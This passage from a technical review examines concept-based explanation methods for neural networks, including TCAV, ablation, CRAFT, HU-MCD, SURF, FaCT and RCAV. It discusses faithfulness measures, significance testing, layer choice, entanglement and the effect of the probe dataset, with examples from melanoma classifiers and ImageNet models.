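One advantage of ablation over TCAV is that its effect shrinks when the vector contains little context. For the network that uses only context, the fall under ablation is then 0.09, whereas the last four vectors all get a TCAV score of 1. But an analyst who sees a fall of 0.09 can't tell whether a slightly contaminated vector caused it or the network makes slight use of the concept. With the pattern CAV, the two networks give similar results, 1.10 and 0.88, although they have nothing in common.

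Ablation therefore tests the vector, whether or not its label is accurate. The fall of 0.88 correctly measures how much this output depends on the direction (0.78, 0.62), and is an error only if the analyst reports it as the output's dependence on the concept.

### Which measures of removal are reliable

Li and colleagues put ablation and addition into one formula. In the notation used here, where h is the upper part of the network, it is

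γ = mean over a of δ( h(a), h(ξ(a)) ).

The function ξ alters the activations, either by ablation or by a small addition, and δ compares the outputs before and after. δ has four versions: the change in the training loss, the divergence between the two output distributions, the change in the output for the predicted class, and the same change for the correct class. Of the eight combinations of ξ and δ, the divergence under small additions was dropped because it was too slow to compute.

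They tested the other seven on 200 concepts in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half of the concepts were single neurons. The other half came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. To find out whether a measure depends on the sample of text, they computed it on ten batches and used Cronbach's alpha, a standard coefficient from psychological testing:

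α = J/(J − 1) · (σ²_all − Σ_j σ²_j) / σ²_all.

J is the number of batches, σ²_j is the variance of the concepts' scores on batch j, and σ²_all is the variance of their scores summed over all batches. α is 1 when the scores are the same on every batch and 0 when scores on different batches are unrelated. Li and colleagues required an α of 0.9.

Six of the seven measures were reliable, including all the ablation measures. The change in loss under a small addition was unreliable, which Li and colleagues attribute to the coupling of gradient and loss during training. Training pushes the average gradient of the loss towards zero, so little but noise may be left to measure.

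The six measures agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall correlation of about 0.5. This means that two measures ranked about three quarters of all pairs of concepts in the same order. Which of two concepts appears more important can therefore depend on whether an analyst measures the change in loss or the change for the predicted class.

Li and colleagues also measured readability, which is how easily people can understand a concept from the text that activates it most. The best automatic measures compare the meanings of the most relevant words. Their rank correlations with human ratings were 0.70 for words in the input and 0.80 for words in the output. Three other measures, including a score that relies on GPT-4 to explain the concept, were unreliable.

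Readability and faithfulness were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0 and 0.3, so a concept that people understand at once may have little influence on the output. A vector can also be readable without being aligned with the intended concept. For example, a vector that represents "car on a road" instead of just "car" could produce very coherent examples.

None of this shows whether a vector is labeled correctly, because the formula for γ contains no label. A measure that attributed the road's effect to "car" in every batch would have perfect reliability. The experiments also covered only language models. Li and colleagues argue that the faithfulness measures apply to images too because they use only activations and outputs. That is true of the formulas, but the reliability figures may not hold for image models.

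### Concepts without labels

Some methods avoid the mismatch between label and vector by starting without labels. They collect activations from images of one class, search them for recurring directions, and show the images or image regions that match each direction best. A person then looks at these and names each direction.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe the search as a single problem. It approximates the activations of each image by a weighted sum of K shared vectors,

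a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_K v_K,

where the weight u_k says how much of concept k the image contains. The methods differ in what they allow. ACE uses clustering, so each image or segment gets exactly one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the vectors to be at right angles. ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), in which no weight or vector entry may be negative, so concepts can only add up. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise. In ResNet50, its relative reconstruction error was 0.57, close to PCA's 0.54, and its concepts changed much less when they repeated the search on other images.

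A concept that helps to rebuild the activations may not matter to the output. In their example, "grass" may be needed to describe the activations for a photograph of a St Bernard but not to classify the dog. Importance therefore needs a second step, and Fel and colleagues treat this step as ordinary attribution with concepts in place of pixels. They feed the weighted sum into the upper part of the network and ask how the output depends on each weight. If the answer is the gradient, the importance of concept k is

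∂h/∂u_k = ∇h · v_k,

which is the concept sensitivity again, evaluated at the approximated activations. CRAFT instead scales the weights at random and measures how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for. Any other method for pixels, such as integrated gradients, can be adapted in the same way.

This also gives deletion and insertion tests for concepts. Concept deletion sets the weights to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and records the output after each step. Concept insertion starts with all weights at zero and restores them. As in the pixel versions of these tests, the score is the area under the output curve.

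In the penultimate layer, Fel and colleagues can prove which importance measures do best. The output there is a linear function of the activations, w·a + b, so each concept contributes exactly

c_k = u_k (w·v_k).

Deleting concepts in order of their contribution c_k, largest first, lowers the output as fast as possible. Integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the weight, and two methods that switch concepts off all give this order. The gradient alone may not, because it leaves out the weight u_k. For example, if two concepts in an image have weights of 10 and 1 and gradients of 0.2 and 0.5, their contributions are 2 and 0.5, but the gradient ranks the second concept higher.

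The proof guarantees the best order for any given set of vectors, whatever their quality. A vector that mixes wheel and road still has a contribution c_k, and the optimal methods will rank it correctly. Fel and colleagues also found that the last layer scores best on their measures, and this is where wide receptive fields include the most context.

If a method discovers concepts without predefined labels, users still have to name them afterward. In one analysis of the class "zucchini", one discovered concept is a zucchini in a vegetable garden. A user looking at the example images might name it "zucchini" or "garden", and the importance score would be the same either way.

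### The result depends on how the concept is deleted

Discovered vectors often overlap, which makes it unclear what deleting a concept should remove. Suppose two concepts have vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an image contains one unit of each, so its activation is a = v₁ + v₂ = (1.6, 0.8). Setting the first concept's weight to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has a component of 0.6 along v₁. Ablating v₁ by projection leaves (0, 0.8), which removes that component but also removes part of the second concept.

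Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, compared ways of deleting concepts on a photograph of a face. They found twelve concept vectors for the class "face" in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, deleted them in a fixed order, and tracked the probability of the class. For vectors from NMF and PCA, deletion by projection and deletion by setting weights to zero gave clearly different probability curves. For vectors from clustering, replacing activations with zeros lowered the probability faster than replacing them with averages. The same concepts in the same order could therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on how they were deleted. One photograph is enough to show that these differences exist, but it is weak evidence of how large they usually are.

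Ablation can also produce activations that no image would, and a similar objection applies to deleting pixels. The result in the two-channel example, (−0.10, 0.12), contains a negative number, which a layer that sets negative values to zero can't produce. Kumar and colleagues applied a detector for unusual activations to an intermediate layer and found that it flagged more images as they deleted more concepts found by clustering or NMF. It flagged none for PCA, probably because that method adds the average activation back in. If so, the concept may not be gone. They concede that the problem is smaller in the penultimate layer, where the output is linear, so the same formula applies to unusual activations as to ordinary ones.

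### Segments without rescaling or inpainting

ACE also introduces a problem before any deletion. It cuts images into segments and runs each one through the network separately. The network takes full rectangular images as input, so ACE enlarges each segment and fills the area around it with grey. Enlarging the segment distorts its proportions and hides its original size, and the network may respond to the grey border.

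In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues propose a method, HU-MCD, that avoids both steps. It gets the segments from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects and their parts. Each segment stays at its original place and size, and the method passes a mask through the network with it. After each layer, the method discards values that depend only on the area outside the segment.

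An earlier version of this masking scheme padded the segment with the average colour of neighbouring pixels, which could blur away the shape of a tightly outlined tyre. HU-MCD therefore applies the mask only after the first convolutional layer, but this lets in a narrow band of the surroundings because the layer has 7-by-7 filters in ResNet50. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, the method first shrinks it so that a background segment does not reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

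This scheme limits how much context each receptive field can take in. At a wheel's position, the only surroundings that can still contribute are a strip of tarmac along the tyre. Context can also appear as a separate concept. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. A "frog" vector fitted on whole photographs could have encoded the hands too.

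The method then groups similar segments and represents each group by a subspace, which is a set of several directions instead of one. Whatever the subspaces don't cover goes into a remainder, so the activations split into parts,

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K + a_rest,

and in the last layer the contributions w·a₁, w·a₂ and so on add up to the class output, apart from the constant offset. The sum is exact for the activations that go into it. HU-MCD computes these from separate segments, however, and the response to a whole photograph need not equal the sum of the responses to its segments.

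Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted image region to one of five groups of examples. Participants chose correctly 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 per cent with ACE and 31 per cent with MCD, the method on which HU-MCD builds, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. HU-MCD also did best when the researchers deleted and restored concepts by masking the corresponding pixels. The matching task shows that the groups are coherent and distinct. It is weaker evidence about the network, because much of the coherence may come from the segmentation model, which was trained on outlines that people had drawn or approved.

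### Surrogate Faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests. They propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) instead, which treats an explanation as a formula. Combining the concepts in the explanation with the importance assigned to each should give the network's output.

The formula, or surrogate, is a weighted sum. For class i it gives

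ŷ_i = Σ_k α_(i,k) · p_(i,k),

where p_(i,k) is the amount of concept k in the image and α_(i,k) is the importance that the method assigns to it. There is nothing to train. SURF then compares ŷ with the network's real outputs in two ways. The first is the mean absolute difference over all classes. The second converts both sets of outputs to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so that 0.2 means that 20 per cent of the probability is on the wrong classes.

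A linear surrogate is reasonable because the network's last layer is linear. Its output for a class is w_i·a, which equals the length of w_i times the component of a along w_i. The class weights are therefore already a concept vector with an importance, and an explanation made of them has zero error.

Kumar and Ahuja used this fact to test the measures that score explanations. They took a ResNet50 adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, and prepared three explanations. The first was perfect, the second had the right vectors with random importances, and the third was entirely random. A valid measure must give the first a perfect score and the others worse ones. They compared SURF with the measures from ICE and ConceptSHAP, a method that selects concepts for how well they preserve the network's accuracy. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the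 rest of the network on them. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network with a million parameters to rebuild the activations.

Each cell gives the share of images for which surrogate and network agree on the top class, followed by the error in probabilities.

| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
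| Random vectors and importances | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

The earlier measures from ICE and ConceptSHAP both failed, and neither uses the importances. ICE's measure therefore gave random importances a perfect score. ConceptSHAP's measure rated the random explanation far above the perfect one. Random vectors can preserve much of the information in the activations, from which a trained surrogate can presumably recover the classes. A version of ConceptSHAP's measure trained on a different loss gave poor scores to all three explanations.

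In the middle row, SURF's surrogate nearly always picks the right class, yet its probabilities are almost as wrong as those of a random explanation. Measuring only top-class accuracy can therefore miss large errors in the probabilities.

The next table compares seven methods on the same network, each with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds its vectors with a singular value decomposition. The random explanation from the check is a rough reference.

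| Method | Error in outputs | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

On both error measures, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP score about the same as random vectors with random importances, and CDISCO scores worse. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. They say this is because most of the methods find the vectors for a class using only images of that class, so the vectors work badly on other images, and because most don't aim to reproduce the network's outputs at all. In a second task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the surrogate for the sparse autoencoder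 differed from the network by 3.7 years on average, and the one for CDISCO by 32.6 years.

This test is harsh on methods whose importances were never meant as coefficients. CRAFT's importances are shares of variation, so a sum weighted by them can have the wrong scale even if they rank the concepts correctly. In earlier work on a modified network with 49 vectors per class, Kumar and colleagues kept CRAFT's vectors but fitted new importances. The error in outputs fell from 4.26 to 0.78, so much of the failure lay in the importances. A user who treats CRAFT's importances as coefficients will still be misled, but one who only wants to know which concept ranks first may not be.

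SURF also casts doubt on the deletion results in which HU-MCD beat MCD. It finds HU-MCD more faithful when both methods use few concepts, but MCD more faithful when they use more. Part of each method's score comes from the remainder a_rest, which can't be shown to a user as a concept.

A good SURF score is not evidence of concept alignment. The perfect explanation of "zebra" is the network's own weight vector for "zebra", which may combine stripes, grass and body shape in a mixture nobody could name as a single concept. In the two-channel example, the vector (0, 1) perfectly explains the network that uses only context, even if the analyst calls that vector "wheel".

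The measure can also miss a contaminated vector. If the explanation is the pattern CAV (0.78, 0.62) with an importance of 0.71, the surrogate is exact for images with both the concept and its context, or with neither, but is off by 0.56 for images with only one. Such images make up a tenth of the probe dataset described earlier, so the average error is only 0.06.

### Where in the image a concept lies

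Earlier methods' measures account only for which concepts an image contains. Kumar and colleagues object that a network may also depend on where those concepts appear. Suppose a layer has two positions, top and bottom, and the "car" output equals the wheel activation at the bottom. An image with a wheel at the bottom gives 1, and one with a wheel at the top gives 0. An explanation based only on the presence of a wheel must give the same prediction for both, and the best single prediction is 0.5. A test based on the set of concepts can't show whether the vector is wrong or only the position is missing.

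Their earlier surrogate therefore gives each concept a weight for every position,

ŷ_i = Σ_j Σ_k α_(i,k) · (a_j·v_(i,k)) · s_(i,k,j),

where a_j is the activation vector at position j and the weights s for each concept add up to 1. In the example, the weights are 0 for the top and 1 for the bottom, and the error disappears.

They tested this on a ResNet50 after removing its pooling step, so that the last layer could treat positions differently. With only the importances fitted, the error in probabilities was 0.216 for PCA and 0.420 for CRAFT. When they also fitted the position weights, these errors fell to 0.055 and 0.203, and all seven methods improved. Some improvement was likely in any case, since the position weights add 49 adjustable numbers per concept.

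Position weights don't help in a network that averages over all positions before its last layer, as most current networks do, because the output depends only on that average. For such networks, the surrogate in the final version of SURF needs no sum over positions. Location can still matter in earlier layers, where filters can detect it through padding, but SURF doesn't apply there because the path from those layers to the output isn't linear.

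### Building the concepts into the network

All these methods have to approximate, because the network they explain computes its output without using their concepts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the network so that it does use them. They start from a B-cos network, which has no offsets and replaces the usual filter response w·x with

(ŵ·x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is the filter scaled to length 1 and B is a constant. The second factor reduces the response when the input doesn't match the filter. For any single image, the whole network then amounts to one matrix multiplied by the input, so every output is an exact sum of contributions.

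A sparse autoencoder sits between two layers and rebuilds the activations from a small number of concepts, chosen from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. The upper layers receive only the rebuilt activations, so the concepts' contributions add up to the class output, and the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the output for "school bus".

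Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran deletion tests in which they removed concepts in order of these exact contributions, of gradients, or of CRAFT's importances. The output fell fastest when they used the exact contributions. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed only a few concepts, which contributed to every decision, whatever the class. When they left those concepts in place, the exact contributions still gave the best order.

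Removing an input can change the output by a different amount than its exact contribution, because the matrix changes with the input. Suppose a single B-cos unit with B = 2 has two inputs of 1 and a filter that weights them equally. Its output is 1.41, and each input contributes half. If one input drops to 0, the remaining input also matches the filter less well, and the output falls to 0.5. Removing an input that contributed 50 per cent of the output therefore reduces it by 65 per cent. Similarly, if yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of a school bus's score, the score for a grey bus would not necessarily be 4.3 per cent lower.

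FaCT also can't explain an ordinary network already in use, because it needs B-cos layers and an autoencoder in the path to the output. Adding autoencoders to B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 per cent. The contributions are exact for the network with autoencoders, whose outputs differ slightly from those of the original B-cos network.

The pixel contributions help distinguish concept from context. In one study, 38 volunteers rated each concept's interpretability on a five-point scale, with or without a map of the contributing pixels. For concepts from early layers, the maps raised the rating by about half a point on average. One of the largest gains, three points, was for a concept that responds to the background.

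The concepts still get their names only after they have been found. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a photograph of basketball that the network had classified as volleyball, and found four concepts that contributed to both the basketball and volleyball outputs, which they describe as a ball, jerseys, a person with a shirt, and limbs. They also used an automatic method that matches each concept to the English word with the most similar activation pattern in a model of images and text. It named the person with a shirt "rugby" and the limbs "flexible", even after the researchers picked the best of three suggestions.

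## Which choices in a test make a network look more sensitive to a concept than it is?

To measure a concept's importance to a network, an analyst must choose a significance test, a layer, comparison images and a source of labelled photographs. Any of these choices can move a TCAV score away from 0.5 even if the network makes little or no use of the concept.

### A test that most random image sets would pass

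Even two random groups of images yield a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues proposed a test. The analyst computes a new vector and TCAV score, typically 500 times, using the same concept images but new random images for comparison each time. A t-test then shows whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain. In a common variant, which Nicolson and colleagues use, the analyst compares the scores with those of vectors that are each fitted to tell one group of random images from another.

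Repeating the procedure more times can make the same small effect statistically significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a t-test against 0.5 gives a t value of 1.1 with 30 runs, which is not significant, and 4.5 with 500 runs, which is highly significant.

A more serious weakness is that every run uses the same concept images. Suppose these are 50 random photographs mislabelled "striped", the CAV is a pattern CAV, and the network's gradient is the same for every image. Each run then compares the average of these photographs along the gradient with the average of 50 new random ones, and the score is 1 if the fixed average is higher and 0 if it is lower. If the fixed average exceeds 70 per cent of such averages, the mean score over many runs will be about 0.7. With 500 runs, any mean outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55 is significant. Only a tenth of random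 image sets have a mean score in that range, so about 90 per cent of these meaningless concepts pass. With 30 runs and a stricter significance threshold of 1 per cent, more than half would still pass.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, looked for such false positives in GoogLeNet, which Kim and colleagues had also studied. As negative controls, they chose concepts and classes that seemed unrelated: textures for "great white shark" and colours for "apron". For both pairs, TCAV gave a significant effect in every layer they tested.

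Their alternative, robust concept activation vectors (RCAV), uses a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the concept labels among the images, fits a vector to the shuffled labels and computes its score, 500 times over. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores lie at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. The mislabelled photographs in the example would pass only about 5 per cent of the time, because their vector is just one more random vector. RCAV also replaces the gradient with an actual step along the concept vector,

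s(x) = h(g(x) + αv) − h(g(x)),

where h is now the probability of the class, v has length 1 and α is 10.

Pfau and colleagues combined both kinds of score with three significance tests. The table gives the share of false positives for textures and "great white shark", before any correction for multiple testing.

| Significance test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
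| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the permutation test, although the actual step also helped. Pfau and colleagues then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. After this correction, RCAV had no false positives for either pair, while TCAV with its t-test still had a false positive rate of 100 per cent.

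A test that never finds an effect also has a false positive rate of zero, so that rate alone doesn't show that a test works. Pfau and colleagues repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments and still found significant effects in some layers, but nobody knows what the correct results of those experiments are. The negative controls are uncertain too. Few sharks have stripes, so adding stripes to a photograph of a shark could really lower the "shark" output, and a drop also counts as an effect. This may be one reason TCAV scores passed the permutation test so often.

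In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a control network on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so that it could not learn what a melanoma looks like. They decided beforehand that its largest concept effect should be less than 25 per cent of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. With TCAV, it was 83 per cent. This figure comes from a single network, because they did not run TCAV on the 17 others they later trained on shuffled labels.

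TCAV did better when Rahman and colleagues tested it on 16 networks, each trained to recognise one known concept, such as irregular pigmentation. To pass, TCAV had to score the right concept highest in most settings. It passed for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks but for none of the four vision transformers. So in convolutional networks, TCAV may often rank the right concept first and still fail to give low scores when no concept matters.

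### Why counting signs hides effect size

The outputs of the shuffled-label network hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real melanoma classifiers. When measured with two other methods, which express effects in units of the output, the shuffled-label network's largest effect was about 2 per cent of the typical value. A TCAV score cannot reflect this difference because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity.

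Counting signs explains only part of the failure. When Rahman and colleagues divided each network's effects by the spread of its outputs, the other two methods' figures rose from 2 per cent to 47 and 45 per cent. The shuffled-label network did respond to some concepts, relative to its own small outputs.

Scores also become more extreme near the output. Nicolson and colleagues point out that if no non-linear step follows a layer, the gradient and therefore the sensitivity are the same for every image, so a single vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Pfau and colleagues observed that scores moved steadily away from 0.5 in later layers, and attributed this to the upper part of the network becoming closer to linear. Kim and colleagues had described a race concept's score for "ping-pong ball" as a stronger signal closer to the final layer, but a score can rise this way even if the network relies no more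 on the concept there. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 95.8 per cent of the scores from Captum, a software library with its own version of TCAV, were exactly 0 or 1.

A permutation test never finds a significant effect, however large, in a layer with no non-linear step after it. The shuffled vectors all score 0 or 1, as the real ones do, so no real score can lie farther from 0.5 than theirs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore do not use TCAV in such layers.

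For neutral concepts, counting signs also makes the result unstable, as in the two-channel example with balanced context. More images do not help, because *α-TCAV* explains that they bring the estimated sensitivity closer to zero but leave its sign as likely to be positive as negative. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* describes averaging the scores from several random sets as the standard procedure, but if the total number of images is limited, each vector gets fewer of them and becomes noisier.

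*α-TCAV* instead fits one vector on all the images and replaces the count with the average of Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α = 1, a sensitivity of 0.01 contributes 0.504 and a sensitivity of 2 contributes 0.977. The score's meaning depends on α, and one of the two recommended settings makes it the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. As the number of images grows, this probability approaches 1 for any positive sensitivity, however small. The scores are more stable with this setting, but they still do not measure the size of the effect.

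### Images with a known effect

To check whether a score reflects the size of an effect, researchers need the same image with more and with less of the concept. Pfau and colleagues built two such datasets. Textured Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes with patterns in place of their original surfaces. Every T-shirt in the training data, for example, has spirals. For testing, the researchers blended the spirals slightly towards zigzags and recorded how much the output changed. The other dataset contains microscope images of lymph nodes. The researchers raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images to create a shortcut, then changed the contrast of test images by a barely visible 3 per cent.

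They then took pairs of images and counted how often each method correctly identified the one more affected by the change. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On lymph nodes, RCAV was right for 92 per cent of pairs and TCAV's sensitivity for 45 per cent, but the 45 per cent comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. In the three other layers they report, TCAV reached 68 to 70 per cent and RCAV 83 to 91. On clothes, RCAV was right for 64 per cent of pairs and TCAV for 53. Taking a step along the vector therefore measured the effect better than the gradient did, but the gap was usually smaller than in the main lymph node result.

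The results on clothes are also poor because a new pattern changes the activations differently for a shirt than for a shoe, so no single direction can represent it well. Pfau and colleagues altered the concept and measured how well a single direction could reproduce the resulting change in activations. Depending on the layer, the best possible direction reproduced 37 to 84 per cent of the change on lymph nodes, but only 24 to 44 per cent on clothes.

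These datasets test faithfulness well because the true effect on each image is known. They are less informative about concept alignment because contrast and fabric patterns have no natural surroundings, and neither do the captions and letter tags in other experiments. Pfau and colleagues also took equal numbers of concept images from each class so that the vector could not encode the class.

### Layers that disagree

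Nicolson and colleagues used Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images, to study the choice of layer. Each image contains four objects that differ in colour, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". Because the researchers define the classes, they know which concepts a perfectly accurate network should use.

They call two concept vectors layer-consistent if adding either one has the same effect on the rest of the network. If f stands for the layers between an earlier layer with activations a₁ and a later one, this requires

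f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

for every image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is linear, or linear plus a function that repeats itself exactly along v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. A step that sets negative values to zero already breaks the rule. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, adding it to −0.5 raises the result by 0.5, and adding it to −3 changes nothing, so no fixed v₂ fits all three cases.

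Nicolson and colleagues measured the distance between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in ResNet50. The distance did not reach zero even when they adjusted v₂ to minimise it. Ordinary "striped" vectors from the two layers gave a larger distance, and random vectors gave a larger one still. They suspect that different layers represent different components of a concept. When they generated images from "car" vectors, those from early layers produced box-like shapes and those from later layers produced recognisable sections of cars.

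TCAV scores for the same concept can conflict between layers. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to raise the output in one layer and lower it in the next, although probes recognised shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in both. In ResNet50, "striped" seemed to matter to "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

To measure how common this is, they computed

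C = |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of layers in which a concept scores above the average for random vectors. C is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if six of eight agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The mean was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet, so most layers agreed. But C was 0.5 or lower for 23 per cent of the concept and class pairs on Elements and for 14 per cent on ImageNet.

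Differences in score between layers exaggerate a network's sensitivity only if the analyst selects the high scores. If the scores in eight layers vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will average about 0.64. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and an analyst should report all of them or choose one in advance.

### Vectors that represent two concepts

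A concept vector is entangled with a second concept if images that contain the second concept score higher along the vector than images that do not. Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced entanglement using three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. Measured by cosine similarity, the "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors fitted to the same concept.

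They then tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour should not matter. Only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in the first version, but "red" also had one in the second. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red and that entanglement caused the high score for "red".

Perfect accuracy does not establish this conclusion, though it is plausible. In the second version every red striped object is a triangle, so a network could use red as additional evidence and still make no mistakes. This could be tested by showing the network red striped squares, which were not in its training data. If the "striped triangles" output rose, the network would be using red, and the score would be at least partly right.

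Concepts that exclude each other distort the test in a different way. On Elements, the vectors for red, green and blue pointed partly away from each other, so the "red" vector also represented "not green" and "not blue". A class that green objects make less likely could therefore appear sensitive to red. The effect was weaker with six colours than with three, and Nicolson and colleagues expect it to be rarer in natural images. On ImageNet, they instead found associations that reflect common surroundings. The vectors most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example photographs for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road.

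### The melanoma case

Nicolson and colleagues showed how much the choice of comparison images can matter, using a ResNet50 trained to recognise melanoma in the ISIC 2019 photographs. They took clinical concepts from another dataset, in which experts had labelled structures such as blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. They labelled three possible artefacts themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

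The probes for clinical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate (guessing gives 50) when the researchers used random lesion photographs for comparison. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when they then used photographs without the structure. Probes for the artefacts reached 80 to 90 per cent.

The new vectors had a different fault. The vectors for "regular vessels" and "irregular vessels" should point in different directions, but the "regular" vector was more similar to the "irregular" one than to any other, with a cosine of 0.11. This pattern disappeared with random comparison images, and Nicolson and colleagues attribute it to the shared comparison images. Another reason is that photographs with either kind of vessel differ from vessel-free photographs in showing vessels, so both vectors partly represent "vessels of any kind".

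None of this was visible in the TCAV scores, which were similar for both sets of vectors and mostly consistent across layers. Irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless judge that neither set of vectors can give meaningful scores. The pattern probably looks plausible because irregular structures are more common in melanomas, so even a poor vector for "irregular vessels" would contain some of the general difference between melanomas and harmless lesions. A melanoma output is bound to be sensitive to that difference.

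To test whether irregularity matters, it is better to compare irregular vessels with regular ones, because both sets then contain vessels. Kim and colleagues proposed such relative CAVs in the original work, for example by fitting "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed" textures instead of random photographs. A high score then means that the output depends on stripes as opposed to dots, though both may matter little.

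### Position in the image

The position of the concept in the example images can become part of the vector too. By Nicolson and colleagues' definition, a vector is spatially dependent if images with the concept in one place score higher along it than images with the concept in another. They made this visible by computing the length of the vector at each position of the layer,

n(i, j) = √( Σ_c v(c, i, j)² ).

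Positions where n is near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity. When the researchers fitted "red" on images with red objects only on the left, n was large mainly on the left. They got similar results on ImageNet after greying out the middle or the edges of striped images.

For a class such as "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes on the left and triangles on the left scored high, while the scores of vectors for the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. Location-specific vectors are useful for testing whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. But an analyst whose example photographs all show stripes on the left would learn only about stripes on the left and might report the result for stripes in general.

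Ordinary example images, with the concept in varying places, gave an even pattern when averaged over 30 vectors, because the uneven patterns of the individual vectors cancelled out. A single vector can therefore give a misleading score in either direction. Repeating the fit helps, unless all the example images show the concept in the same position. In the melanoma case, the "dark borders" vector responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images improved the probes for all three artefacts and made more of their TCAV scores significant, but "ruler" still appeared to raise the melanoma output in one layer and lower it in another.

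### The source of the labelled photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same network twice, once with ADE20k as the probe dataset and once with Pascal. The network recognises 365 kinds of scene, and both datasets are parts of Broden.

One method fits a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the labelled objects in an image. With labels from the ADE20k dataset, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With labels from the Pascal dataset, they were plaything and road. "Corn field" depended on field, plant, sky and streetlight in one explanation, and on tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard in the other. Another method, which names individual channels, gave 60 of 123 channels very different names depending on the dataset. One channel was named "pool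 table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

The concept vectors also differed between datasets. For 32 concepts that occur in both, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Yet the vectors recognised concepts well in their own dataset, ranking an image with the concept above one without it 92 per cent of the time on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the images are the cause, since dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's photographs and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Some of the discrepancy may be unrelated to the choice of dataset, because many different vectors can separate the same images in a layer with many activations. Comparing vectors fitted on two halves of ADE20k would show how much.

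One proposed remedy is a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes the explanation more relevant to the images the network usually processes, but it also preserves the usual surroundings of each concept, such as roads around cars. An analyst who wants to separate a concept from its surroundings needs a balanced probe dataset instead.

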